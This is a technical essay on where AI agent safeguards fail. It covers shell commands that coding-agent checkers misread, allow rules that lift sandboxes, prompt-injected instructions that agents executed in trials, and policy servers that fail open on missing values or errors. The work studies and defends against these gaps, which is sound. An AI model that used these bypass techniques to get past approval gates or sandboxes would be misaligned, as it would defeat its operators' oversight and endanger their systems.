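Lenient handling of tool calls can cause damage even without an attacker. An OpenClaw user reported in issue 56560 that files and folders with strange names had appeared in an agent's workspace. The names were pieces of tool calls. Wu Long describes the incident in *When Tool Call JSON Leaks Onto Your Filesystem*.

The user had assigned web searches to a sub-agent, a helper that the main agent starts. The sub-agent ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model, which OpenClaw reached through two intermediary services. The model's output arrived as broken fragments instead of complete tool calls. According to Wu Long, OpenClaw's parser could not assemble the fragments into valid calls but did not reject them either. Some fragments reached the file-writing tool, which treated them as file paths and created files and folders with those names.

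Wu Long identifies three failures: the model produced malformed output, the parser let it through, and the writing tool accepted names full of message punctuation. Wu Long regards the model's error as the one to expect, especially when several services convert the message. A parser should therefore return either a complete tool call or an error. This is harder when output arrives piece by piece, because the software must decide when a call is complete.

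*Taming Tool Calling with Kimi K2.5*, a report from another OpenClaw user, Trilogy AI, leaves some doubt about the parser's role. It covers several weeks of running 18 agents on the same model. Trilogy AI's engineers found whole shell commands and the text of an email in the field for a file's location. In those cases the model had confused one tool with another, and the calls may have been readable. If that also happened in issue 56560, a stricter parser would not have helped, and only the writing tool could have rejected the calls. Trilogy AI got its largest improvement by cutting the tools offered to an agent from more than 20 to five or six.

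In the MCP library, an attacker could benefit because a gateway and a library read the same field differently. In OpenClaw, message syntax became a file name as text passed from one stage to the next, with no second reader involved. The only harm to the user was a cluttered folder. A sandbox that confined the agent to its workspace would have allowed all of these writes, since the writing tool is meant to create files there.

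## Coding agents that check one reading of a command and run another

A coding agent's tool call often contains code in a second language. The agent's most general tool runs commands in a shell, the program that starts other programs from typed text, and it receives each command as a single argument. That argument is itself a small program that can start several utilities, pass data between them and send their output to files. The harness, the policy server and the tool may therefore all receive it intact and still interpret it differently. A component that checks the command has to parse this text as well as the message around it.

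Few developers want to approve every command, so a coding agent's harness runs the commands that its rules class as safe and asks for approval of the rest. Attackers can influence which commands the agent proposes by planting instructions in a repository or a bug report. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) examined eight coding agents and found that in all of them the harness checks its own reading of a command, then gives the original text to a shell, which reads it again.

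### A gate that passes on the original text

Li models the enforcement point and its checker as a single gate. For a command text *s*, the gate computes

decision(*s*) = rules(parse(*s*))

Here parse(*s*) is a list of simple commands, each with a program name and its arguments, and the decision is allow, ask or deny. If the decision is allow, the gate sends the shell the text *s* instead of the list that the rules evaluated. The gate may also set how tightly the sandbox confines the command.

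The outcome, Eff(*s*, *σ*), is the set of programs that start and lasting changes made to files when the shell runs *s* in state *σ*. The state covers the agent's workspace, the other files on the machine and the environment variables, which are named settings that programs inherit.

The decision therefore depends on parse(*s*), while the effects depend on *s* and *σ*. A shell replaces wildcards with matching file names and variables with their current values, so the same text can have different effects in two folders. Intrusion detectors in the 1990s had a similar problem. A checker on the same machine as the shell can look up more of the facts it needs than they could, but it must look up the same facts the shell uses, and those facts must not change before the command runs.

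Li calls an input active if running it has at least one effect that the policy prohibits. A violation occurs when a gate allows an active input. A garbled command that does nothing therefore does not count as a failure if the gate allows it, or as a success if the gate blocks it.

### Eight checkers compared with one shell

The eight products are Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and OpenAI's Codex CLI, in versions from November 2026. Li used each vendor's checker unmodified, since a reimplementation could have introduced new differences. The ParseGap software gives an input to the checker and separately runs the same input in Bash 5.2, a widely used Linux shell, inside a container with a fresh workspace and no network access. Monitors record every program that starts and every lasting change to the workspace and to selected places outside it.

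The main test policy was read-only. It allowed a list of utilities for inspecting files and prohibited all lasting file changes and all programs outside the list. Li configured each product to match this policy as closely as its settings allowed. Reading files outside the workspace did not count as a violation, so the results don't measure how often an allowed command could expose a secret.

Of the 4,546 test inputs, 4,174 were active. These included 33 replays of published attacks, 55 cases that misused documented features of approved utilities, and 28 that altered files in the workspace. The other 4,058 came from combinations of grammar features, attack templates and automatic mutations.

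Violations in these and later tests traced back to 17 root causes, after Li merged variants that went through the same decision path.

| Kind of root cause | Number |
|---|---|
| The checker and the shell divide the command differently | 7 |
| A later rule overrides a correct warning | 1 |
| The checker overlooks what an approved utility's arguments, environment settings or output files can do | 5 |
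| The gate removes confinement, or a danger classifier misses risky commands | 2 |
| The product allows commands by default when it runs unattended | 2 |

Li counts the first 15 as defects in enforcement. The last two are choices by the vendors.

### Where approval and execution part

The first gap is a parser differential, a problem also found in web servers and login libraries. Two of the products use the same open-source parser, which treated a second command as part of the text of the first in certain inputs, so the list of commands it passed to the rules omitted the second. One of these products had a list of forbidden commands, 15 hand-written guards for particular utilities and a check on file locations. None of these was triggered, because they all relied on the parser's incomplete list.

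The override in the table is different because the parser read the command correctly. A product's checker detected a nested command and returned "ask", but a later step let a user's rule for the outer command change that to "allow".

The second gap remains even when the checker and the shell split a command the same way. Many utilities that people use to read files can also write files or start other programs, depending on their arguments or environment variables. A rule that approves such a utility by name approves those uses too. Of the 55 utility cases, the strictest of the eight checkers allowed 9, the next strictest allowed 20, and the other six allowed between 39 and 47.

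Better parsing did little to prevent this. Five of the eight checkers allowed no more than 4% of the 405 grammar combinations, which mainly test parsing, but three of those five still allowed 39 or more of the utility cases. The rules class a program as a reading tool even though it can also write. The shop's goodwill credit had a similar problem, since every component read it correctly but the policy server put it in the wrong category.

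The third gap is that Codex CLI runs a command outside its read-only sandbox if the command matches an allow rule. When Li ran the 55 utility cases inside the sandbox without allow rules, none left a lasting change to a file. With allow rules for inspection utilities, 39 of the 55 matched a rule. Li took the figure of 39 from the checker's verdicts and confirmed in ten live runs that the sandbox never started.

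OpenAI documents this behavior. OpenAI's *Rules* states that an allow rule lets a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt, and its *Running Codex safely* explains that the purpose is to let the agent get through ordinary engineering work quickly. Li still treats the behavior as a defect, and a developer who had asked for a read-only sandbox would probably agree. "Allow" grants two permissions at once, to run without asking and to run outside the sandbox, and a developer may want to grant only the first.

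Claude Code, which was not among the eight, connects the two layers in the opposite way. When a user turns on its sandbox, the sandbox by default replaces the general approval request for commands run inside it. If the check misreads such a command, the sandbox still confines it. Anthropic also warns users that a rule on command text "isn't a security boundary around the program" and calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile".

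File rules have a similar weakness with symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Before version 2.1.7, Claude Code did not strictly apply deny rules to files it reached through these links, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026). Claude Code's file tools now check both the requested path and the file it leads to. An allow rule must match both, while a deny rule needs to match only one, so the stricter result applies when the two disagree. When a tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location.

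### Live runs with two models

A checker's mistake matters only if a working agent can trigger it, so Li ran all eight products with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and asked the agents to execute commands the checkers had wrongly allowed. In 28 control runs per model, Li confirmed that the gates were active.

All 16 pairs of agent and model produced at least one prohibited effect. Fourteen pairs, covering seven products, did so under restrictions Li had configured. The other two used a product that by default permits most shell commands in unattended use, so its gate worked as the vendor intended.

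With restrictions configured, the prohibited effect occurred in 56 of 66 trials. In the other ten, a product's gate blocked the command only twice, in the same test run once with each model. DeepSeek's model issued no command in six trials, and in two it wrapped the command in a form that triggered a request for approval. More violations were thus avoided because the model issued no command than because a gate blocked one, partly because Li had picked commands that the gates were known to allow.

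Li requested the commands directly in these trials, so they show that the effects are possible but don't measure how often attackers would achieve them. In a smaller set of trials that was closer to a real attack, Li planted the instructions in a repository's introductory file. In the two products tested this way, the prohibited effect occurred in 9 of 9 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 3 of 9 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

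### Public advisories and other tests

Vendors had been disclosing flaws in command approval for more than a year. Li reviewed public security advisories from July 2025 through October 2026 and, after removing duplicates by identifier, counted 171 that describe a way to bypass shell approval. Ten mainstream coding agents account for 58 of them, and OpenClaw accounts for the other 113.

The total depends heavily on how much a project discloses. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) retrieved 602 published advisories of all kinds for OpenClaw from January 31 to May 15, 2026, or nearly six a day. A vendor that fixes flaws without announcing them would hardly appear in such a count. Li also does not explain how advisories were classified as approval bypasses, so another researcher might get a different number. The 171 advisories are therefore a poor basis for ranking products, though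 they are good evidence that the problem recurs across them.

*ASTELD* (2026) attributes four of OpenClaw's flaws to inconsistencies between the command a person approves and the command that runs. It compares them to time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaws, a known class in operating systems in which something changes after the check. In OpenClaw, nothing had to change because the check and the execution used different representations of the same action from the start. *ASTELD* also observes that nobody had formally specified what correct approval means for any agent system. Li's model, published about three months later, specifies this for the path from the gate to the shell, but not for what an approval prompt shows a person.

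Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security firm Adversa AI found a mismatch between the command filter and the shell in all but one of the agents it surveyed. A review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), cites tests of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands, in which 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

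Command rules can still make attacks less likely to succeed. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six coding agents with individual protections switched on and off, on programming tasks containing planted malicious instructions. Lists of permitted commands reduced the attack success rate by 48.1 percentage points and lowered the score for legitimate work by 1.5 points. Lists of forbidden commands reduced the attack success rate by 40.4 points and raised the score for legitimate work by 5.2 points, partly because some attacks would have spoiled the result.

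Li searched for commands that checkers misjudge, whereas Zhu and colleagues planted fixed instructions and recorded whether the agent carried them out. Five of the eight checkers still allowed fewer than 10% of Li's 968 attack templates. A command rule can therefore stop many attacks that were not designed to evade it, but an attacker who studies the checker needs only one command that it misreads. Zhu and colleagues tested each type of list on only two tasks, so their exact percentages may not hold for other tasks. They also found that about half of the protections they could confirm across 40 products are off by default.

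### Compiling a command once

The ruby-saml flaw suggests that a program should act only on the exact data that passed the check. Li's remedy, ShellPlan, applies this idea to shell commands. It compiles the command text once into a tree called a plan. Each node names a program, its arguments, its environment settings and the files it uses for input and output. The plan is checked against the rules, and if it passes, ShellPlan starts the programs directly through the operating system, without passing the text to a shell.

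ShellPlan interprets only part of the Bash language, which limits how much it has to get right. It escalates everything else to a person, or refuses if nobody is available. OpenAI's Codex CLI already does something similar, splitting a command into parts only if the command is simple and otherwise applying its rules to the whole command. But Codex still passes the approved text to a shell.

Compiling once closes only the first gap. An earlier prototype of ShellPlan, which had no information about individual utilities, allowed 32 of the 55 utility cases. Li then added descriptions of the permitted arguments for 20 common utilities, and ShellPlan escalates any argument that a description does not cover. It checks the arguments before running anything and again after filling in wildcards and variables, because this step can turn a file's name into an argument that wasn't in the original command.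 To address the third gap, ShellPlan never changes the sandbox, whatever it decides about a command.

Li proves two theorems about the design. The first, called single interpretation, has two parts:

- If ShellPlan cannot compile *s*, or the policy rejects the plan, ShellPlan runs none of the commands in *s* and opens none of the files to which *s* redirects input or output. It runs at most a fixed set of read-only probes.
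- If the policy accepts the plan, every process that ShellPlan starts directly is either a command from that plan that passed its final checks or one of the probes. No part of *s* goes to a shell.

The proof is by induction on the depth of the plan. A command nested inside another has its own, shallower plan, so if the statement holds for every shallower plan, it holds for the deeper one.

This theorem covers which programs ShellPlan starts, but not what those programs then do. A second theorem limits their effects under two assumptions. The first is that the inherited environment, the settings outside the workspace, and the installed programs are trustworthy, so the attacker controls only the workspace's files and the text that the agent reads. The second is that each of the 20 utilities matches its description, which means that, given permitted arguments, it writes no files beyond a few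 known exceptions and starts other programs only where trusted settings specify them. If both assumptions hold, a plan that uses only these utilities can change only approved files and those exceptions. The theorem does not limit what programs started through trusted settings may do.

The second assumption could introduce a new differential, because ShellPlan and the utility both parse the same arguments. Li tested 1,213 options to check whether both programs treat the same ones as taking a value. The first round of tests found nine mismatches, and the final round found none. This is encouraging, but the tests cover particular versions of the utilities, and an update could change their behavior.

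Neither theorem guarantees that a plan does what Bash would have done, so Li tested this. ShellPlan matched Bash exactly in all 343 comparisons on commands from one collection of real agent sessions. It accepted 434 of the 1,523 commands in a separate collection written by people, and one of those printed less text than it would have in Bash. Li had predicted no mismatches. In the older design, a misreading like this could have let an attack past the gate. In ShellPlan, the check still applies to what runs, but the agent may draw a wrong conclusion from the output.

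### Two other ways to narrow the gap

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) tests a gate that judges a structured action instead of shell text. The action lists the operation, the objects it affects and where their paths resolve. Each approval produces a single-use credential tied to the exact arguments and to the files' identity and content, so a changed or repeated request fails. When the program that runs commands consulted this gate, the number of harmful test commands that took effect fell from 25 to zero, and the gate blocked no harmless ones.

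Structured actions did not remove every ambiguity. An agent could submit an action in structured form or as command text for another component to translate. Jing found that the two routes assigned different roles to one field, so the gate gave opposite answers to the same request depending on how it arrived. The 313 test cases from an earlier study had not exposed this mismatch. Even when the gate no longer has to interpret shell syntax, the components still need to agree on what the structured message means.

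GitHub's draft *Bash Command Parser Specification* defines how the permission checker for its Copilot software kit splits a command. It also includes a method for generating tests, which developers can use to detect when two versions of the checker differ. But GitHub's team derived the draft from its parser's existing behavior, so a checker can conform to the specification and still parse a command differently from Bash.

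### What ShellPlan blocks and what it costs

ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 active attack cases. Li then compared it with other defenses on nine attack tasks and ten benign ones, each run in full, using ten models. The guard model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, accessed over a network. Nobody was available to approve escalated commands, so these failed, and the agent could try another way.

| Defense | Successful attacks (of 90) | Benign tasks completed (of 100) | Median delay per task |
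|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | none |
| One vendor's rule-based checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 milliseconds |
| Guard model | 6 | 87 | 6.06 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 milliseconds |

The guard model was about 4,700 times slower than ShellPlan, but a six-second delay is small for an agent that works for several minutes. The six attacks that succeeded against the guard model are probably a stronger argument against it, because an attacker can often try again. However, agents completed 13 more benign tasks with the guard model than with ShellPlan. With only 90 attack runs, the data are also compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 4% against ShellPlan. In a further test with 250 attack runs, again no attack succeeded against ShellPlan, while 146 succeeded without a gate, though Li ran the two conditions in separate batches.

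ShellPlan mostly reduced task completion in weaker models. Six frontier models completed 56 of 60 benign runs with ShellPlan and all 60 without a gate, while four smaller models completed 18 of 40 with it and 33 without. When ShellPlan refused a command, the frontier models often rewrote it in a form that ShellPlan accepted, and the smaller models managed this less often. Four of the ten benign tasks were designed to require shell features that ShellPlan does not support, so the overall drop from 93 to 74 completed runs probably overstates the loss for ordinary work with a strong model.

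ShellPlan's results on commands from real agent sessions were more mixed. Li fixed the procedure and predictions for this test before running it. In 48 recorded sessions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real projects, ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps, or 75%. In 12 sessions with another agent, OpenHands, it accepted none of 108, because every command began by changing the working folder, which ShellPlan does not support. Li thinks support for this could be added. Until then, OpenHands would have to write its commands differently to run usefully behind ShellPlan.

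Coding agents must also run a project's tests, and tests are arbitrary programs. When Li added a test-running program to the policy, 44 of 398 accepted commands had effects that the policy prohibited, all from test runs. The second theorem does not cover such programs. A gate can confirm that the agent started the approved test runner, but only a sandbox can limit what the project's code does afterwards.

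Li's benchmark counted every attack escalated to the user as blocked, but the user may approve it, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did with a dangerous command. ShellPlan keeps the number of questions fairly low. It escalated 12 of 161 ordinary read-only commands, while the two strictest vendor checkers apart from Continue's escalated 28 and 37. ShellPlan also accepted none of 316 commands that were not read-only.

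### A single author, eight products and unpatched flaws

Li, the study's only author, built both the attack suites and the defense that blocked every attack in them. The total of 4,174 attacks overstates their variety. About 97% are grammar combinations, templates or mutations, many of which probably exercise the same few weaknesses, and Li did not remove duplicates across suites. The 55 utility cases and the comparisons on other people's data are more informative than the total.

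Two rounds of auditing found 14 security problems in earlier versions of ShellPlan. A third round, on the version that produced the published results, found one more, in which a prepared folder could bypass a protection for version-control data. An independent team might find others. The theorems rule out some kinds of failure if the code matches the model, but most of the problems found involved files and links that changed or led somewhere unexpected. Handling those cases safely requires both the assumptions and the code to be right in detail.

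Li tested open-source agents and openly available command-line tools on Linux, with one version of Bash, and left out closed products whose terms forbid automated testing. The maintainers of Roo Code and Continue had stopped development before Li submitted the findings. The results therefore apply directly to six maintained products, and the rates may not hold for Windows or other shells.

Li privately reported the new flaws to the active vendors and the maintainers of the shared parser on November 22, 2026. The 90-day disclosure window ends on February 20, 2027. The published version omits the exact inputs for unpatched flaws, so outside researchers cannot yet repeat that part of the work.

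## Policy servers whose answer is neither yes nor no

In the coding agents that Li tested, the checker often misread the command. An enforcement point can also misread the checker's verdict, particularly when it comes from a separate policy server. The server may find no rule that covers the request, hit an error partway through a rule, or never reply. The enforcement point can only run the tool call or block it, so it has to choose one for every possible outcome. Widely used policy systems differ in how they choose, and one reversed its defaults between versions.

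### XACML's four decisions

XACML 3.0, an access-control standard that the consortium OASIS published in 2013, gives a policy server four possible answers:

- Permit, which allows the request
- Deny, which refuses it
- NotApplicable, which means that no policy matches the request
- Indeterminate, which means that the server could not decide, for instance because a rule contains an error or needs a value that the request lacks

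Suppose the shop writes its limit as a single rule that permits refunds of up to 500 dollars, and the agent requests 900. The rule does not match and no other rule exists, so the server returns NotApplicable instead of Deny. The manager who asked for the limit would say it forbids this refund, but under XACML the shop has no policy on refunds that large.

The outcome then depends on the enforcement point, and XACML defines three kinds. A deny-biased enforcement point allows a request only on a Permit. A permit-biased one blocks a request only on a Deny. A base enforcement point allows on a Permit and blocks on a Deny, but the standard leaves its behavior undefined for NotApplicable and Indeterminate, so whoever builds it has to choose.

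A decision can also come with obligations, which are tasks the enforcement point must carry out, such as sending an alert. The table shows how all three kinds apply to the 900-dollar request.

| Situation | Server's answer | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only rule permits refunds up to 500 dollars | NotApplicable | Undefined | Blocks | Pays |
| The rule requires an amount, but the server cannot find one | Indeterminate | Undefined | Blocks | Pays |
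| A second rule denies all other refunds | Deny | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| The second rule also orders an alert that the enforcement point does not understand | Deny with an obligation | Unclear | Blocks | Pays |

The last row follows from the standard's exact wording. When obligations accompany a Deny, a permit-biased enforcement point "shall deny access only if it understands" them and can carry them out. Under a literal reading, if a rule refuses a refund and requires an alert to the manager, such an enforcement point could allow the refund if it can't send alerts.

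The wording for a Permit is safer but incomplete. A base enforcement point may let the request through only if it understands the obligations, and the standard does not specify what it should do otherwise. Andrea Margheri, who was writing a formal semantics for XACML, asked about this in OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a mailing-list thread from May 2012. One reply pointed out that the policy server cannot detect whether the enforcement point complied. Nick Duan added in the same thread that if a Permit requires sending an email and the email server is down, the enforcement point has to refuse an approved request, even if the email is not essential. He suggested that the committee consider removing obligations from the standard.

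The OASIS draft of XACML 4.0 merges obligations with advice, which an enforcement point may ignore, into a single "notice" with a flag to tell them apart. An enforcement point that overlooks the flag would treat an obligation as optional. A related OASIS draft, ACAL 1.0, keeps XACML's four decisions.

### Missing values in XACML

XACML compares field names character by character. If the agent writes "total" where the rule refers to "amount", the server treats the amount as missing. By default, a rule that matches on the amount then doesn't match, and the server reports no error. If the rule's author has marked the amount as required, the rule evaluates to Indeterminate instead.

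This default is risky for rules that deny. If the shop permits refunds in general and denies those over 500 dollars, a request without a readable amount does not match the denial, and the server returns Permit. OASIS warns about such rules with the example of a policy that grants access unless the person is a credit risk. Under that policy, the server grants access to a person who is a credit risk if it lacks that information.

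When the server returns an Indeterminate answer, it can attach a status code for a missing value and list the fields it needs. The enforcement point may then resend the request with those fields filled in. An XACML server also tracks whether a rule it couldn't evaluate could have led to a permit, a denial or either. It uses this information to combine several rules but leaves it out of the reply.

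In its security guidance, OASIS recommends adding a policy that denies whatever the other policies don't cover. Many web servers treat NotApplicable as permission. OASIS says this may be safe only in "a closed environment" where every application uses exactly the syntax that the policies expect. Elsewhere, a policy can fail to match a request that is spelled unusually, and the request goes through. The guidance also says that an enforcement point must deny access without an explicit Permit, and it cites the standard's own definitions, but those require this only of deny-biased enforcement points. The definitions prevail because the guidance isn't binding, but developers who relied on different parts of the document could build enforcement points that behave in opposite ways.

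### An empty reply from Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source policy engine whose rules can produce any value, not just yes or no. If no rule produces a value, the result is undefined. According to its *REST API Reference*, the server's main interface then returns status 200, the web's code for success, and leaves out the result field. A separate interface for webhooks, programs that expect a fixed reply format, returns 404 instead, the code for "not found".

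In an example from the documentation, a rule allows a request if a flag is true. When the flag is false, the server returns an empty object. An enforcement point that proceeds only if the result is "true" blocks this request. One that checks only the status code, or blocks only if the result is "false", lets it through.

The server sends the same empty success response if the enforcement point requests a rule that does not exist, perhaps because someone renamed it. The enforcement point therefore can't distinguish a refusal from a missing policy. A developer called Robinyo posted a log of one such reply, from June 2025, on a gateway project's issue tracker. The reply has status 200 and contains only an identifier for the decision.

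An undefined result can also hide an error. If a built-in function fails, the engine continues evaluating the policy unless the caller has asked it to treat such errors as fatal. Policy authors can avoid much of this trouble by giving each rule a default value, so that the server always returns something.

Other products resolve such cases inside the policy engine. HashiCorp's *Language*, the documentation for its policy language Sentinel, specifies that an undefined final result counts as false and that the calling program can find out that the result was undefined. Cerbos, another policy server, has "no concept of 'no opinion'" and denies a request unless a rule grants access. In contrast, Styra's *Policy Authoring* describes a gateway integration for Open Policy Agent that allows all requests until someone writes a policy to deny them. Moving a policy from one of these systems to another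 can therefore change what happens to requests that no rule covers, even if every rule stays the same.

### Forbid rules that Cedar skips

Cedar, the policy language in AWS's refund example, has only two answers. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, define the decision as follows:

Allow ⇔ at least one permit policy evaluates to true, and no forbid policy evaluates to true

Cedar returns Deny in every other case, including when no policy matches. It has no equivalent of NotApplicable, so with the shop's single rule, it would return Deny for a 900-dollar refund.

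Cedar also has no equivalent of Indeterminate. It ignores any policy that raises an error. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) gives two examples, a misspelled attribute name and a numerical comparison of values that aren't numbers. Ignoring a broken permit policy can only take permission away, but if the broken policy is a forbid, Cedar may allow a request that the policy was meant to block.

As a result, two versions of the shop's policy that agree on every complete request can disagree when the amount is missing:

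| Policy | Effect of a missing amount | Cedar's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Permit refunds of up to 500 dollars | Cedar skips the permit policy | Deny |
| Permit all refunds, but forbid those over 500 dollars | Cedar skips the forbid policy | Allow |

AWS's example uses the first form, which fails closed. Many people would find the second more natural because it states the limit as a prohibition.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) works through an example of the second form. One policy allows connections in general, and another forbids connections to an administrative system unless they come from the administrators' network. The application records the network only for connections from that network and omits the value for all others. When the value is missing, the forbid policy raises an error and Cedar skips it, so Cedar allows exactly the connections that the policy was meant to stop. The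 reply includes the error in its diagnostics, but the decision is a plain Allow.

Cutler and colleagues used Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, to prove that Cedar denies a request whenever some forbid policy evaluates to true. The theorem also holds in this example, because the forbid policy never evaluates to true. Under XACML's usual method for giving denials priority, an error in the deny rule would have produced Indeterminate, and a deny-biased enforcement point would have blocked the connection.

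Cedar handles errors only by skipping the policy that caused them, though according to a comment in its source code, the developers debated other options. If every error blocked the request instead, one person's faulty policy could lock out users whom everyone else's policies allow. For an agent that can pay out money, I would accept that risk and block the request.

Cedar's documentation instead recommends checking policies against a schema, in which developers describe the expected fields. A validator flags policies that could raise errors, including any that use an optional value without first checking that it exists. Validation is optional, and its guarantee covers only requests that match the schema, so an enforcement point should also reject requests that don't. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes an agent toolkit that generates the schema from the agent's tool definitions,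 so developers find a misspelled argument name when they set up the agent.

One Cloud Please mentions another safeguard, overriding any Allow that comes with errors. This requires no policy changes, but the enforcement point must read the diagnostics as well as the decision.

NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a permission service built on Cedar that returns "allow" or "deny". The service can also return "skip" in batches where a condition lets it stop early. An enforcement point that blocks only on "deny" would let skipped requests through.

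### Kubernetes and its changed defaults

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, can be set up to require approval from outside programs before a change takes effect. These programs, called admission webhooks, act as policy servers, and the Kubernetes API server enforces their decisions. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, whoever registers a webhook can choose what happens if it fails or times out. "Ignore" lets the change through, and "Fail" rejects it.

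If the setting is absent, Kubernetes fills in a default. Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* records that several defaults changed between two versions of the registration format:

| Situation | Default in the older version (v1beta1) | Default in the newer version (v1) |
|---|---|---|
| The webhook fails or times out | Allow the change | Reject the change |
| A request uses another name for a listed resource | Skip the webhook | Call the webhook |
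| Time allowed for a reply | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |

Kubernetes introduced the newer version in release 1.16 and accepted both until release 1.22. Between those releases, two registrations that left out the failure setting could have opposite effects if they named different versions at the top of the file.

The second row of the table concerns synonyms, which occur when Kubernetes offers the same type of object under several names, usually an old one and its replacement. With exact matching, a webhook registered under one name does not receive requests that use the other, although both change the same object. With equivalent matching, the API server converts the object to the form the webhook is registered for, then calls the webhook. This is a good fix for synonym fields in general, because the component that has the information about synonyms also does the conversion.

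The repair works only while Kubernetes still serves both names. Once it removes the old name, it no longer treats the two as equivalent, and a webhook registered only under the old name stops receiving requests made under the new one. Kubernetes therefore advises developers to register webhooks for stable versions.

Operators can also set conditions that determine whether a check runs at all. Under its published rules, Kubernetes skips the check if any condition is false, even if another raises an error. If none is false but at least one raises an error, the outcome depends on the failure setting.

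Kubernetes webhooks now fail closed by default, but a product can override this. One example is KEDA, an add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program are running. According to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, version 2.13 registers its webhooks with "Ignore", so changes go through unchecked when the webhook is unavailable. KEDA's developers had a reason to prefer this, since a broken webhook that fails closed can block the changes needed to repair it. An administrator who has read only the Kubernetes documentation may assume that every webhook fails closed.

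The agent design in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* can change a call's arguments after the policy check. Kubernetes also avoids this problem. Some of its webhooks can modify an object, so the Kubernetes documentation recommends that developers who need to check the final version use a separate type of webhook that runs after all modifications.

### AuthZEN's single yes-or-no field

The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group has written a common interface so that an enforcement point from one vendor can use a policy server from another. The server's reply has one required field, a decision that is either true or false. A reply without a decision is invalid, which removes the ambiguity of Open Policy Agent's empty reply. The server sends a refusal with the HTTP success code, and error codes mean only that it could not process the request.

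Under AuthZEN, a policy server that distinguishes four outcomes has to reduce them to yes or no before it answers. It can put the reason in an optional context field, but the vendors of the server and the enforcement point must then agree on what that field contains. When the server is unreachable, the enforcement point gets no decision and still needs its own rule.

### Policy services for AI agents

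In 2025 and 2026, vendors began to offer policy services specifically for agents. The same questions apply to these services, and their introductory documentation covers only some of them. Surapani and colleagues name runtime enforcement as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

Google Cloud's semantic governance service uses a language model to apply rules written in plain English to each proposed tool call. In one of Google's examples, which resembles the shop's policy, a rule disallows automatic refunds above $75, and the service rejects a refund of $89. A gateway intercepts the model's response and sends the proposed call to a policy engine, along with the rules and the conversation. The engine returns ALLOW or DENY. If it denies the call, it replaces the call with a denial message before the response reaches the agent.

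This design leaves little room to misread a verdict, because the agent never receives the forbidden call. But the engine must read every supported model provider's response format the same way the agent does. Operators must also ensure that the gateway's authorization policy matches the web path of each model interface their agents use. A request on an unmatched path would presumably never reach the engine, much like a Kubernetes request under an unlisted name.

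Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for MCP gives one of three answers: allow, deny or require approval. It applies its rules deterministically instead of using a language model. Developers can write the rules in YAML (a common format for settings files), Open Policy Agent's language or Cedar.

Amazon's AgentCore Policy uses Cedar, and AWS specifies that it denies any request that no policy matches.

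Google's service appears to do the reverse. It blocks calls that break a rule or depart from what the user asked for. Operators can switch off the second check, and then a call that no rule covers should go through. A rule attached to the refund tool does not apply to other tools, so the 800-dollar goodwill credit from the shop example would go through. AgentCore Policy would block the credit unless a policy permitted it. Microsoft's toolkit has to reconcile rule languages that differ on this point. When no rule matches, Cedar returns Deny, while Open Policy Agent may return nothing. Microsoft's announcement does not explain how the toolkit handles this difference.

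AgentCore Policy relies on Cedar, so it would presumably skip a forbid policy that raises an error, unless validation catches the error first. Neither Google's overview nor Microsoft's announcement specifies what happens when a rule cannot be evaluated or the policy engine is unreachable. An operator can test the second case by stopping the engine in a test environment and checking whether tool calls continue.

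AgentCore Policy has a log-only mode, in which the engine records whether it would have allowed each call but blocks none. This is a sensible way to try out new rules on real traffic, but the log then contains denials for calls that ran anyway. The meaning of a denial therefore depends on whether the mode was on. A monitor that counts every denial as a blocked action would report protection that was not in force. Neither Google's overview nor Microsoft's announcement describes such a mode.

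## What a coding agent does when its safety check fails to answer

Anthropic documents what happens in Claude Code when a hook crashes, hangs or returns something unreadable. Hooks are small programs that users attach to fixed points in the agent's work. A hook can be a script, a web service, a tool on an MCP server or a prompt to a Claude model. Hooks that run just before a tool call can block it, so each one acts as a small policy server, with Claude Code's harness as the enforcement point.

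Suppose the online shop's engineers use Claude Code to maintain their website and write a script meant to stop the agent from changing the live order database. Before each shell command, the harness runs the script and passes it a JSON description of the tool call. The script can reply through its exit code and the text it prints.

### Exit codes and printed decisions

An exit code is a number that a program passes back to whatever started it. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives it three meanings:

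- 0 means that the check ran. Unless the script also printed a decision, the call moves on to Claude Code's ordinary permission rules, which may still block it or ask the user.
- 2 blocks the call.
- Any other number is a "non-blocking error", and the call normally moves on to the same permission rules.

By Unix convention, however, a program that fails exits with 1. If the shop's engineers follow that convention, their script can detect a command that would erase the orders, but it won't block the command and will only add an error notice to the transcript. Python and Node.js also exit with 1 when a script stops on an unhandled error, so most bugs in a check have the same result. Anthropic warns about this and tells authors to exit with 2 if a hook enforces a policy.

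A script has finer control if it prints a JSON object, which can allow the call, deny it, ask the user or defer the decision. Deferring pauses an automated session until the program running the session supplies an answer.

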